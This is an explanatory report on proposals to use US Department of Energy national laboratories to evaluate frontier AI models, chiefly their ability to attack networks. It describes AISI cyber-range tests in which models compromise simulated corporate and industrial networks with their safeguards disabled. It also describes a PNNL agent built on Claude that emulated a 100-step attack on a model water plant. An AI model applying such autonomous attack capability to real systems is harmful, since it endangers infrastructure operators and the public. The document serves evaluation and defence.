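# Proposals to Test Frontier AI Models at the US Department of Energy's National Laboratories

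## The national laboratories and what a hands-on cyber test is

The US Department of Energy (DOE) oversees 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from nuclear physics and biology to the design of nuclear weapons. Since 2023 the White House, DOE and members of Congress have repeatedly proposed using these laboratories to build and test frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The proposals include FASST, an AI initiative that DOE announced in 2024, a series of bills in Congress, and the Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science programme that replaced FASST in November 2025. Part of the interest concerns hacking, since some AI models can now break into simulated company networks without human help, and governments want to know how well each new model can do this. In June 2026 an executive order gave the job of measuring that ability to the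 National Security Agency, the Defense Department's signals-intelligence and cyber agency, rather than to DOE.

### Who owns and runs the laboratories

The government owns most of the laboratories, and private contractors run them. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a report for Congress, counts 16 of the 17 as research centers that depend on federal money but are run by outside contractors. Some contractors are universities, such as Stanford, which runs the SLAC accelerator laboratory, and Princeton, which runs a plasma physics laboratory. Others are companies or partnerships that exist to run one site. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the council of the laboratories' directors lists as government-operated (NLDC, 2021).

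The arrangement dates from the Second World War, when the government wanted scientists it could not easily hire under its own rules. Contractors are exempt from many federal restrictions on pay and hiring. In return for long contracts, they accept conditions that affect AI testing. A laboratory may receive sensitive and proprietary data that an ordinary contractor would not see, but it must stay free of conflicts of interest and may not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. It may work for other agencies only where the private sector lacks the capability. So if another agency asked a laboratory to test a company's unreleased model, the laboratory would have to show that it could do something commercial testing firms could not.

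DOE's Office of Science oversees ten of the national laboratories and conducts most of the department's basic research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). Three others, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Livermore design warheads, and Sandia engineers the non-nuclear parts. Other parts of the department oversee the remaining four, including Idaho National Laboratory.

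The weapons laboratories are very large and do much of their work in secret. According to Gallo's figures for fiscal year 2024, Sandia spent about $4.6 billion of federal research money, Los Alamos $3.9 billion and Livermore $2.2 billion. Together they spent half of the $21.3 billion total for the 16 contractor-run laboratories.

The laboratories' experience with secrets is one argument for bringing frontier models to them. A developer would want strong protection for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run it. But the laboratories' record is mixed. Two computer hard drives went missing at Los Alamos in 2000. In 2004, the mishandling of classified data and a laser accident that partly blinded a student closed the laboratory for seven months, at a cost of $370 million. Aging facilities are also a problem across the whole system. Gallo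 cites a 2024 government report that put the average age of the laboratories at 46 years, against a design life of 40 to 50, and rated nearly 40 percent of DOE facilities substandard or inadequate.

The AI proposals also repeatedly mention a headquarters office, the Department of Energy's *Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response* (CESER). CESER leads the department's work on protecting energy infrastructure from cyberattack, physical attack and natural disaster, and carries out DOE's legal role as the lead federal agency for risks to the energy sector. It funds research on cyber defence and shares information about threats with energy companies. Its field would include a test of whether a model could break into a power company's control systems, but not a test against an ordinary office network.

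### Permission and money

A plan to use the laboratories needs legal authority and funding, which Congress normally provides in separate laws. An authorization creates or continues a programme and permits Congress to fund it, and an appropriation provides the money.

*Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process* (Heniff, 2012) explains that House and Senate rules put authorization before appropriation, but Congress can skip the authorization. An appropriation for an unauthorized programme "in effect, carries its own authorization", according to the Government Accountability Office, quoted in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2020). An authorization without an appropriation, however, provides no money. Several of the plans to test AI at the laboratories had neither an authorization nor an appropriation. An executive order or a departmental announcement can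 still start work on such plans, but only with powers and funds that DOE already has.

### What "testbed" can mean

Many of the proposals promise an "AI testbed", often without saying what would be in it. The word covers three different things.

A hardware testbed is a computer or group of computers on which researchers try out new AI chips or build new models, to learn how fast a chip is or how well a training method works.

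A red-teaming platform is a set-up for attacking a model. Testers give the model inputs designed to make it fail, for example by revealing instructions for a weapon or private data from its training.

A cyber range is a closed network that engineers build as a target, so that people or programs can attack it while testers record what happens. In a hands-on cyber test, an AI model with tools attacks a target network. Of the three, only a cyber range can be used for such a test.

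The differences matter because funding one kind of testbed does not provide another. A laboratory could install the newest AI chips without learning whether a given model can hack. It could also run an excellent red-teaming platform and find that a model refuses nearly every request for help with a cyberattack, but still not know what the model could do if someone got past the refusals.

DOE itself uses these terms loosely. The Department of Energy's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that the department is building testbeds to give developers safe and secure ways to test new AI tools, which could fit more than one of the three kinds. The page lists "adversarial testing" separately and says that this covers cyber threats to the power grid, which could mean asking a model for help with an attack on the grid or having it attack a simulated one. The department's announcement of the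 FASST roadmap, *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is vaguer still. It promises supercomputers, scientific models and "insight into properties of AI systems at scale", but describes no test in which a model attacks a network.

### How a hands-on cyber test works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, has published its procedure in some detail. The main target in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, is a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". AISI planted a 32-step route through it, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to follow it.

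A language model on its own only produces text, so the testers next connect it to a program, usually called a scaffold, that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models there worked from a virtual machine running Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with hacking tools. They could reach the network but had no login credentials for it.

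The model also needs a goal that the testers can check. On Zero Energy, the goal was to take administrative control of the Windows machines in the company's research domain, and the proof was obtaining the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account. AISI gave the models this goal but no hints about how to reach it.

The testers then set a limit, because a failing model could otherwise go on indefinitely. The limit may be a number of actions, a period of time, a sum of money or a number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones. The size of the limit affects the result a good deal. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers work with the AI security company Irregular, models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the testers raised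 the token budget from 10 million to 50 million. AISI also found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. A finding that a model "cannot" do something on a range therefore always depends on the budget, and a government that used small budgets to set its threshold for concern would probably set it in the wrong place.

The testers then repeat the attempt, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, was the first to finish The Last Ones, but it did so in only 3 of 10 attempts, so a single attempt would probably have failed. Even ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, which is one reason to be careful with small differences between models.

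Finally, testers score the model. Where a range has a planted route, they can count how many of its steps the model completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 without ever finishing. Counting steps shows progress that a pass-or-fail score would hide, but it can also mislead. Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", which tests attacks on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as power grids and water plants. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never properly reached the industrial part, so the failure was little evidence of how well it could attack industrial systems. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished Cooling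 Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

Zero Energy has no planted route, so there were no preset steps to count, and the main result is whether the model got the hash. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and one more was stopped by an unrelated infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

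At that price, a dozen runs of the newer model cost about $2,000, which is the cheap part of such a test. Building a network worth attacking is harder. For that, AISI brought in the US security company SpecterOps and had the UK's National Cyber Security Centre help review the design.

### Why a question set is not enough

A much simpler way to test a model is to ask it questions about hacking and mark the answers against a key. This needs no target network and produces scores that are easy to compare, but it measures only what the model knows. In a cyberattack, the attacker makes a long series of decisions and has to notice when something has failed, work out why and try something else, so a model can do well on the questions and still get lost after a few steps on a network.

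AISI's own methods have moved in this direction. It began in 2023 by probing models through chat, then turned to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. These are small hands-on tests, each of a single skill, and the best models now solve nearly all of them, so only ranges can still tell the strongest models apart. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's suite of narrow challenges on every attempt, even with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens.

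Neither The Last Ones nor Cooling Tower had anyone defending it, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy was better protected, with automated security software on its machines, but it had no security team watching, no cloud services and no real users. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' stronger protections because it did not work well on the virtual machines. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization.

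Errors in the set-up can also make a test easier than intended. A mistake in Zero Energy's router gave the models access from the start to internal services that AISI had meant them to work to reach. It is unclear how much easier this made the task, but the difference may have been large.

AISI ran the test with the internet off and the models' cyber safeguards disabled, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Disabling the safeguards matters for any laboratory that wants to do the same work, because testers who have only the public version of a model will measure its refusals along with its ability. If a commercial model's weights are not published, the developer has to agree to provide any other version.

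Ranges also go out of date quickly. No model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026, and by December two models were solving a much harder network every time. AISI is planning a new version of Zero Energy with tighter isolation, one starting position outside the network and one inside it.

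## The laboratories' cyber ranges and control-system test sites

Several national laboratories had built targets for cyberattacks long before anyone proposed testing frontier models on them. They used the targets to train the people who defend power companies and water plants, look for weaknesses in equipment, and study how an attack on a computer can damage a machine. Most of the targets involve operational technology. This makes them interesting for AI testing because AISI's published tests have mostly used office networks, with Cooling Tower as the main exception.

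### Physical, emulated and simulated targets

*SCEPTRE*, a report from Sandia (Sahakian, Abate and colleagues, 2025), compares three ways to build such a target. A physical testbed consists of real equipment running real software. It is the most realistic option, but it is expensive to run, takes a long time to set up, and may break during an attack. An emulated testbed runs real software on virtual machines, which are programs that behave like separate computers. It is less realistic but much easier to rearrange. A simulation is a simplified model of how a system behaves. It is usually the quickest to set up and the least realistic.

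The choice matters for AI testing because an attacker breaks into a computer by finding flaws in its software or configuration. A fully simulated network contains no real software, so it has no real flaws to find. Simulation is less of a problem on the physical side of a plant. If a model has taken over a pump's controller, the testers mainly need the water level to respond correctly, and a good simulation can reproduce that. The laboratories' sites mix the three approaches in different proportions.

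### Idaho's power grid and control-system laboratories

The largest of the sites is at Idaho National Laboratory, the country's main center for nuclear energy research. Its power grid testbed lies on 890 square miles of desert and gets its electricity from a commercial utility. The laboratory's *National Security Test Range Facilities* (2024) lists eleven substations, a control center and 78 miles of transmission line at 138 kilovolts. One 16.5-mile line is used only for experiments.

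The laboratory finished a major upgrade of this grid in January 2022, which took almost ten years and cost nearly $40 million, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *A decade in the making, Idaho researchers unveil enhanced electric power grid* (2022). The upgraded grid has four pads where researchers can install large equipment, and operators can isolate sections for risky demonstrations. In July 2021, before the official opening, researchers ran a full-scale cybersecurity experiment there with a mobile substation and protective relays, which cut off power when they detect a fault.

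Idaho National Laboratory has published different figures for the size of the grid. In 2022 it reported up to 32 miles of distribution line, the lower-voltage lines that bring power to customers, and a top voltage of 138 kilovolts. Its March 2026 poster, *Critical Infrastructure Test Range Complex (CITRC)* (2026), lists 5 miles of distribution line and a top voltage of 345 kilovolts. The shorter length may leave out lines that researchers share with other users of the site.

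Everything on this grid is physical equipment, so line crews reset and reconfigure it for each experiment. The laboratory keeps a stock of spare parts. Instruments record voltage, current and the brief disturbances that follow a fault. Government agencies, the military, utilities, equipment makers and academic researchers can all use the site.

In a test of an AI model, such a grid could show what happens to a transformer or generator after an attacker gains control of it, which virtual machines alone cannot show. But much of the uncertainty about a model is whether it can reach the controls at all, and answering that takes many attempts. A grid that depends on a line crew is probably best kept for checking results already obtained on a cheaper range.

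Idaho's indoor laboratories are closer to what a hands-on cyber test needs. The Cybercore Integration Center has 80,000 square feet of space, 20 research laboratories and secure rooms for classified work. The Controls Laboratory has separate platforms for oil and gas, chemicals, electricity distribution, transport, water treatment, and heating and ventilation. Idaho National Laboratory's *OT Cybersecurity Capabilities Catalog* (2024) lists penetration tests (authorized attempts to break in), searches for vulnerabilities, and exercises between attacking and defending teams as uses of these platforms. Staff can surround the real control hardware with a simulated company network and run several exercises at once, with analysts joining from other parts of the country. Idaho also has a water testbed with pressurized pipelines, household plumbing and automated controls.

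Staff at Cybercore also examine industrial components for CyTRICS, a programme that works with infrastructure companies to choose the most important products, test them and improve their design. This work teaches the staff in detail how real products fail, which anyone would need to know to plant a realistic attack route through a control system, as AISI did in its office network.

Idaho's clients include DOE, the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and private companies. It has both classified and unclassified laboratories and networks, so it could probably run a test whose results the government wanted to keep secret. It was already offering field-scale tests of control systems in 2004, under its earlier name, INEEL.

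### Scale models of plants and railways

Idaho also hosts part of a set of smaller targets, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State hosts the rest. The set belongs to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure. CISA's *Control Environment Laboratory Resource* lists five platforms at each laboratory. Idaho's are a building management system, a chemical plant, two kinds of electrical substation and a compressor station for oil and gas. Pacific Northwest's are a hydroelectric dam, a railway line, a seaport, a water treatment plant and a wastewater plant.

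Each platform is about the size of a ping-pong table, according to Scott Warnick, an engineer at Pacific Northwest, in Ocean Science & Technology's *New Cybersecurity Platform to Protect U.S. Harbors*. But the controllers are commercial products of the kind that real plants use, from several manufacturers. *S9 Presentations* (Huddleston, 2023), a set of slides for visitors from the energy sector, lists Siemens controllers on the chemical plant, Emerson equipment on Idaho's compressor station and Allen Bradley equipment on the dam, each communicating in its own way. Testers could therefore find out whether a model that defeats one manufacturer's equipment can also defeat another's.

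Huddleston also said that an attack on the chemical plant platform can spoil the mixture or make a tank overflow, and that an attack on the transmission substation platform can cause electrical arcing at a switch.

The platforms combine real and simulated parts. The water treatment plant at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, has real pumps, valves, tanks and sensors, and programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run such equipment. In two treatment steps, air replaces ozone and LEDs replace the ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the water. The platform can reproduce several failures of a real plant, including badly treated water, an overflowing tank and operators who no longer know what the plant is doing.

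The engineers also built reusable models of a company's office network and connected them to the industrial equipment. They checked the models' accuracy with industry partners, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Control Environment Laboratory Resource*. An exercise can therefore cover the whole route from an employee's computer to a pump. This would help with the problem AISI had with Cooling Tower, because testers could measure the two abilities separately by starting some attempts in the office network and others right beside the controllers.

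So far, people have mostly carried out the attacks in the laboratories' cyber exercises. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Security Professionals Face Cyberattacks in Real-Time Trainings at PNNL* (2024) describes a typical exercise. The staff invent a company with an organization chart and a network of real computers. An outside team, for example from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, scripts the attacks. Then a red team attacks, and a blue team of visiting professionals tries to work out what is happening. The red team can then cause failures that the staff defined beforehand, such as a change in the water level. The blue team wins by documenting as much of the attack as it can. The exercises also produce data for researchers who develop defensive tools.

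Federal agencies, infrastructure companies, state and local governments and universities can use the platforms in person or remotely. In Idaho Falls in April 2025, CISA and its partners trained several energy companies and a group from Louisiana State University, the first US university to be invited. Such sessions are fairly rare; Pacific Northwest had run four for industry by October 2024 and expected to run one more that year.

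### Claude and the model water plant

In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to attack the model water plant. They wanted to speed up adversary emulation, in which defenders rebuild a known attack and run it against their own systems to see whether their protections stop it. Defenders usually start with only a written report of the attack. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), turning that report into a working copy can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, because programmers have to sift through hundreds of tools and fix errors by hand.

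The team, led by data scientist Loc Truong, built an agent called ALOHA around Claude. A person describes an attack in plain English. The agent works out the steps and runs them with Caldera, a free program from the nonprofit MITRE that helps defenders rehearse attacks. If a step fails, the agent tries to fix it. It then launches the rebuilt attack against the target on an isolated network. The defenders strengthen the target, the agent attacks again, and the cycle repeats.

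The attack on the water plant had more than 100 steps, and the laboratory estimates that ALOHA needed three hours for work that would normally take weeks. The agent also showed some ability to improvise. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that when one of the tools the researchers had given Claude failed during a run, Claude reached the same goal with a different known method. Truong gave a similar account in SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*. A network fault had blocked a download the attack needed, and the agent reached its objective in a way the team had not planned.

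The estimate of the time saved is uncertain. Neither the laboratory nor Anthropic reports that a human team rebuilt the same attack for comparison, so the "weeks" are a general figure for this kind of work. They also do not say how many runs there were or how many succeeded. Anthropic says the three hours covered rebuilding the attack, while the laboratory says they covered defending against it, which would also include strengthening the plant. The drop from weeks to hours is large enough that a more careful measurement would probably support the same conclusion, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

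Unlike AISI's Zero Energy test, which gave the models no hints, the ALOHA experiment started with a person's description of an attack that somebody had already worked out, and with tools that the researchers had prepared. It therefore shows that an AI model can make skilled defenders much faster, but not whether the model could have figured out how to break into the water plant on its own.

The result is also dated, because the team used Claude Sonnet 4, which was no longer one of Anthropic's most capable models when the company published its account. The team tested ALOHA on only one platform in this study, and Truong named trials on other types of system as the next step.

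Other organizations cannot easily repeat the work. Truong would like to release ALOHA as open-source software, but his colleague Kristopher Willis was more cautious. The laboratory would first have to show that the software was safe to publish, and it might not get permission.

Even so, the project is a useful precedent for cooperation between a laboratory and an AI developer. Anthropic supplied the AI model, and Pacific Northwest supplied the test water plant and the people who understood it. Anthropic argues that neither could have done the experiment alone. The company has an interest in presenting its government partnerships this way, but the argument is convincing here because AI companies do not normally own such plants. The laboratory paid for the work from its own research investment in generative AI, so the project did not have to wait for a new programme.

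### Sandia's emulated networks

Sandia National Laboratories has spent nearly two decades developing targets that need little or no special hardware. It calls this work Emulytics, a blend of "emulation" and "analytics", and can run the emulations on anything from a laptop to a cluster of several hundred servers. Around 2010, Sandia researchers wanted to study botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, inside an isolated copy of the internet. They described their work as a step towards emulating ten million machines or more.

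The basic tool is minimega, a free program that starts and manages large numbers of virtual machines. Designing a realistic network for those machines to imitate is slow work, so Sandia researchers tried to automate it. *Automated Discovery for Emulytics* (2020) describes software that turns a map of a real network into an emulated model. The researchers demonstrated it on the network of a large 2016 supercomputing conference. Such software could help AI testers replace ranges that have become too easy for models, since they would not have to design each new one from scratch.

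Another Sandia tool, SCEPTRE, adds industrial equipment. It simulates a physical process, such as a power grid, a refinery or a railway. Virtual controllers read measurements from the simulation and send commands back to it, as if they were attached to real sensors and switches. A virtual network connects the controllers to the software that operators use in real plants, using the same industrial protocols. If an attacker opens a circuit breaker, the simulated grid responds and the operator's screen changes. In a worked example, Sahakian and colleagues attack a fictional utility, the Day Valley Power Authority.

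A program called phēnix sets up the whole system the same way each time from a configuration. Testers can return to the starting point without repairing anything and safely run attacks that would wreck real hardware. One mid-sized server is enough for most system models of reasonable size, so a laboratory with a rack of servers could run many copies at once.

SCEPTRE also has limits that would affect a test. Its virtual controllers run at the speed of real ones, so testers can run more copies but cannot speed up an attempt. The virtual controllers do what a real controller does but do not contain any particular manufacturer's firmware, the built-in software where many real flaws lie. A test might therefore understate what a model that is good at finding such flaws could do in a real plant. Engineers can fix this by wiring a real controller into the emulation, but then they can run only as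 many copies as they have controllers.

Both minimega and SCEPTRE are open source, so an AI company or another government agency can use them without going to Sandia. Other laboratories have taken an interest in them, including the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado (formerly NREL), which covers both in a technical report on emulation and linking simulations together. Sandia's claim to a role in testing probably rests more on the experience of the people who built the tools than on the tools themselves.

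### Adapting the sites to AI models

The laboratories' engineers could explain how an attack would affect a working plant, which ordinary cybersecurity testers usually don't know. If a model opened a breaker in a test, the log would show a success, but an engineer who knows the grid could say whether customers would have lost power or whether an operator would have closed the breaker again within minutes. The physical platforms help answer the same question, because a pump may not do what the attacker wanted even when its controller accepts the command.

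The most obvious weakness is the shortage of copies. Pacific Northwest has one model water plant, and a dozen attempts as long as those on AISI's Zero Energy range would occupy it day and night for more than a week. Comparing several AI models, or testing one with several budgets, would take months. Emulation avoids this problem, so testers could use an emulator like SCEPTRE for most attempts and the physical plant to confirm that an attack works on real equipment.

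Scoring would also need work. In the training exercises, people watch the attack and discuss it afterwards, which works well for teaching but poorly for comparing models. The failures that Pacific Northwest staff define beforehand would be a good start for an automatic score, because a sensor can register that a tank has overflowed. Testers would still need a way to count the steps a model completes before the failure, as AISI counted steps on The Last Ones. This is easier on an emulated system, because a program can watch every virtual machine.

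The harder problem is that the exercises follow a script, so the staff know roughly what the red team will do to the equipment and can prepare for it. An AI model picks its own actions, as Claude did when its tool failed, and may change settings that nobody thought to watch. This matters little on a virtual machine, which the testers can delete and replace. On a physical platform, someone would have to check after every attempt that each controller was back in its original state, because an unnoticed change could make the next attempt easier or harder.

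## The 2023 executive order and the FASST initiative

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave AI instructions to more than 20 federal agencies. Under the part concerning DOE and its laboratories, the Energy Secretary had 270 days, until late July 2024, to draw up a plan for "AI model evaluation tools and AI testbeds" (Federal Register, 2023). The Secretary also had to carry out the plan as far as the law and available appropriations allowed, but the order provided no new money.

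### What the order asked DOE to do

The evaluation tools had to measure whether a model could "generate outputs" that might represent threats in at least six areas: nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure and energy security. Hacking was not on the list, although a cyberattack on a power company would fall under the last two. The phrase "generate outputs" fits a model that answers questions about weapons better than one that breaks into a network step by step.

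DOE also had to design the tools for AI systems somewhat more capable than those available at the time, develop safeguards against the risks, and use existing solutions where possible.

The order gave most of the cyber work to other departments. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had to start an initiative on benchmarks for harmful AI capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Defense and Homeland Security departments had to try using AI to find and fix flaws in government software. Commerce had to make developers of the most powerful models report their red-teaming results, including any on a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. NIST had to coordinate with the Energy Secretary, so the laboratories could contribute, but the order did not require DOE to run a hands-on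 cyber test.

The order's definition of "testbed" left open what kind DOE had to provide. It covered any "facility or mechanism equipped for conducting rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of a technology, which could include a rack of experimental chips or a mock water plant. Another passage used the word to mean a machine for building AI, asking DOE to work with companies and universities to build scientific and energy models on its computers and "AI testbeds". DOE could therefore meet its deadline without connecting an AI model to a cyber range.

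### What DOE delivered

The order called for an office to coordinate AI and other new technologies across the 17 laboratories. DOE opened its Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies in December 2023, with Helena Fu as director.

In April 2024, around the order's 180-day deadline, DOE announced a first batch of work. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces New Actions to Enhance America's Global Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists reports on AI and the power grid, a risk assessment by CESER, and VoltAIc, a $13 million project to speed up permits for clean energy. As part of VoltAIc, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was developing PolicyAI, which was not a safety test but a "test bed" for software that helps officials with environmental reviews.

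CESER's work was more closely related to hacking. *Accelerating AI Sustainability and Innovation at the Department of Energy* (Das, 2024), a report for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, summarizes four risks that CESER identified, including that attackers could use AI to plan and carry out cyber or physical attacks on energy infrastructure. CESER's next step was to bring energy companies and technical experts together to discuss such risks. It did not announce an experiment to test how well a model could mount such an attack.

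The 270-day deadline fell on July 26, 2024. That day the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported that agencies had finished every task due by then. It said DOE had new and expanded testbeds and evaluation tools and was using them to study risks to critical infrastructure, energy security and national security. It included no test results.

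Most of these testbeds were for hardware. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* counts seven laboratories with dedicated AI testbeds, ranging from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes. They include machines from Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI processors, and chips that imitate the way neurons work. DOE had been building such testbeds for decades, so the order probably did more to expand and relabel an existing programme than to create one.

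Teams at the laboratories also used these computers to red-team AI models. DOE described the computers as a neutral platform that could hold sensitive data, and said it was working with other agencies to evaluate risks in areas including weapons of mass destruction and cyber security. A September 2024 DOE slide deck, *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies*, also listed "cyber threats" alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in a line on model evaluation under the order.

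These two mentions are the best evidence that DOE's model testing under the order covered cyber risks. Neither names a model, describes a target network or gives a result, so it is unclear whether the teams had a model attack anything or only asked it questions.

DOE was more specific about chemical and biological risks. In October 2024, DOE and the Commerce Department announced an agreement, signed earlier that year, that allowed the laboratories to provide staff expertise and technical capacity to the US AI Safety Institute, the testing body Commerce had set up inside NIST. The Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) lists classified evaluations of models' chemical and biological risks as a key area of joint work. It also mentions risks to critical infrastructure, but no joint cyber evaluation.

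### What ended when the order did

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Within days, he issued a second order that directed White House advisers to review all policies, rules and other actions that agencies had taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

Revoking the executive order ended an instruction to DOE whose main deadline had passed six months earlier. It also ended the instruction to Commerce to collect companies' red-teaming results, which could have helped DOE decide which models to test.

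The revocation did not by itself close the new office or remove any computers. In September 2025, DOE's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) still listed the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies among the parts of the department working on AI. Late in 2026, the DOE web page *What is Super Intelligence?* still listed testbeds and adversarial testing against cyber threats to the power grid. But its wording closely follows DOE's 2024 page on AI, so it is weak evidence that anyone was still running the tests.

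### FASST before and after its launch

The idea for FASST predates the order. In September 2023, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that promotes the use of science in policy, submitted a statement for a Senate energy committee hearing on DOE's role in AI. He supported two proposals, a DOE office for emerging technologies and FASST. *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Energy's Role* (Kaushik, 2023) described FASST as a multi-billion-dollar annual programme. Biden's order, issued the month after the hearing, called for the office but did not mention FASST.

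DOE announced the initiative on May 7, 2024, at an AI exhibition in Washington. Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk asked the audience to imagine something like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". Fu told Axios (*DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*) that FASST would work on problems that private companies would not or could not invest in, and would focus less on the general models behind chatbots. This set it apart from a plan to test frontier models, nearly all of which are general models made by companies.

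Rick Stevens, who headed computing research at Argonne National Laboratory and helped design FASST, gave a fuller account to a DOE advisory committee later that month. He suggested 11 possible foundation models (large models that users can adapt to many tasks), each for a field of DOE's work, from particle physics to the electric grid. Each would need about 100 people to develop and evaluate it.

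On July 16, 2024, DOE published a roadmap with four pillars: data, computing, models and applications. The laboratories would turn their classified and unclassified scientific records into collections that AI developers could use. The computing pillar covered new energy-efficient supercomputers, faster networks and agreements with manufacturers. DOE would then train scientific models on the data and apply them in areas such as batteries, cancer drugs and national security, in some cases by connecting the models to robotic laboratories that run their own experiments.

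The Department of Energy asked the public for advice on the plan on September 12, 2024, inviting replies from AI developers, universities, data center companies, startups and civil society groups. Its *Request for Information on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology* (2024) also mentions work it had already done in partnerships with BridgeBio on cancer drugs and Microsoft on battery materials.

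### Safety and testing in the FASST documents

The models pillar was called "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI Models and Systems", but the Department of Energy's summary of it in its September slides was mostly about building scientific models. The summary mentioned safety as a benefit of that work, since developing very large models would help researchers "predict and manage emergent behaviors", meaning behaviors that the developers did not plan. A laboratory could learn a good deal about AI this way, but mainly from its own models. The summary included no plan to test companies' models before release.

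Under the data pillar, DOE would also let partners use its data to "train, test, and validate" scientific models. Testing here means checking whether a model's predictions, such as the strength of a new alloy, are accurate.

Two of the computing questions in the request for information were about hardware testbeds. DOE asked how FASST could support competition among hardware makers, including through its existing testbeds, and how more small companies and new research teams could learn to apply for time on them. A separate question sought advice on the department's "ongoing AI red-teaming and safety tests", especially those on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers. Such tests would need a red-teaming platform, and DOE was already doing this work without FASST, as the word "ongoing" shows.

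None of the questions concerned a cyber range, and neither the request nor the slides' summary of the four pillars mentioned hacking or cyberattacks. The slides, which came from the office that wrote the request, did list cyber threats under the executive order. DOE seems to have treated cyber evaluation as part of its work under the order without ever including it in FASST.

Kaushik argued in a 2023 statement that FASST should include classified platforms for evaluating "potential adversarial AI systems", and that DOE should assess models from countries beyond the reach of US regulation. He did not say whether evaluators would have the models attack a network or only ask them questions. The request for information a year later did not include his proposal.

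### The money

The $12 billion figure often linked to FASST comes from the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a bill that Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced on July 10, 2024, six days before the roadmap. Utility Dive reported that the bill set an annual budget of $2.4 billion for five years. The bill would also have written FASST into law, but Congress never enacted it. Even if it had, DOE would still have needed an appropriation.

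DOE's actual AI budget was much smaller. FYI's *'AI for Science' Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024) reported that the department had asked Congress for $455 million for AI-related projects in fiscal year 2025, 53 percent more than it spent in fiscal year 2023. That puts its 2023 spending at about $300 million. The request covered AI projects across the department but not FASST, which DOE had not yet announced. DOE did not publish a separate figure for testing models.

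Stevens told the advisory committee that Biden's order gave DOE a mandate for FASST's objectives but no money beyond existing appropriations. He gave no cost estimate, though he thought the initiative would fit within the $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research that a group of senators had just proposed. Kaushik, by then at the consulting firm Beacon Global Strategies, called the $455 million a starting point and told Axios that DOE would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years.

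Most of that money would have gone towards building AI. Stevens estimated that DOE would need about 2,000 more staff, and that training the FASST models could "completely consume" the Office of Science's two largest supercomputers. Cyber tests need far less computing because the testers run a finished model, and AISI's runs on Zero Energy were cheap. A lack of billions in funding therefore does not explain why FASST had no cyber tests. DOE would still have had to pay for a suitable range and staff to run it, but a small part of its existing AI budget could have covered this.

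### Arguments over DOE's role

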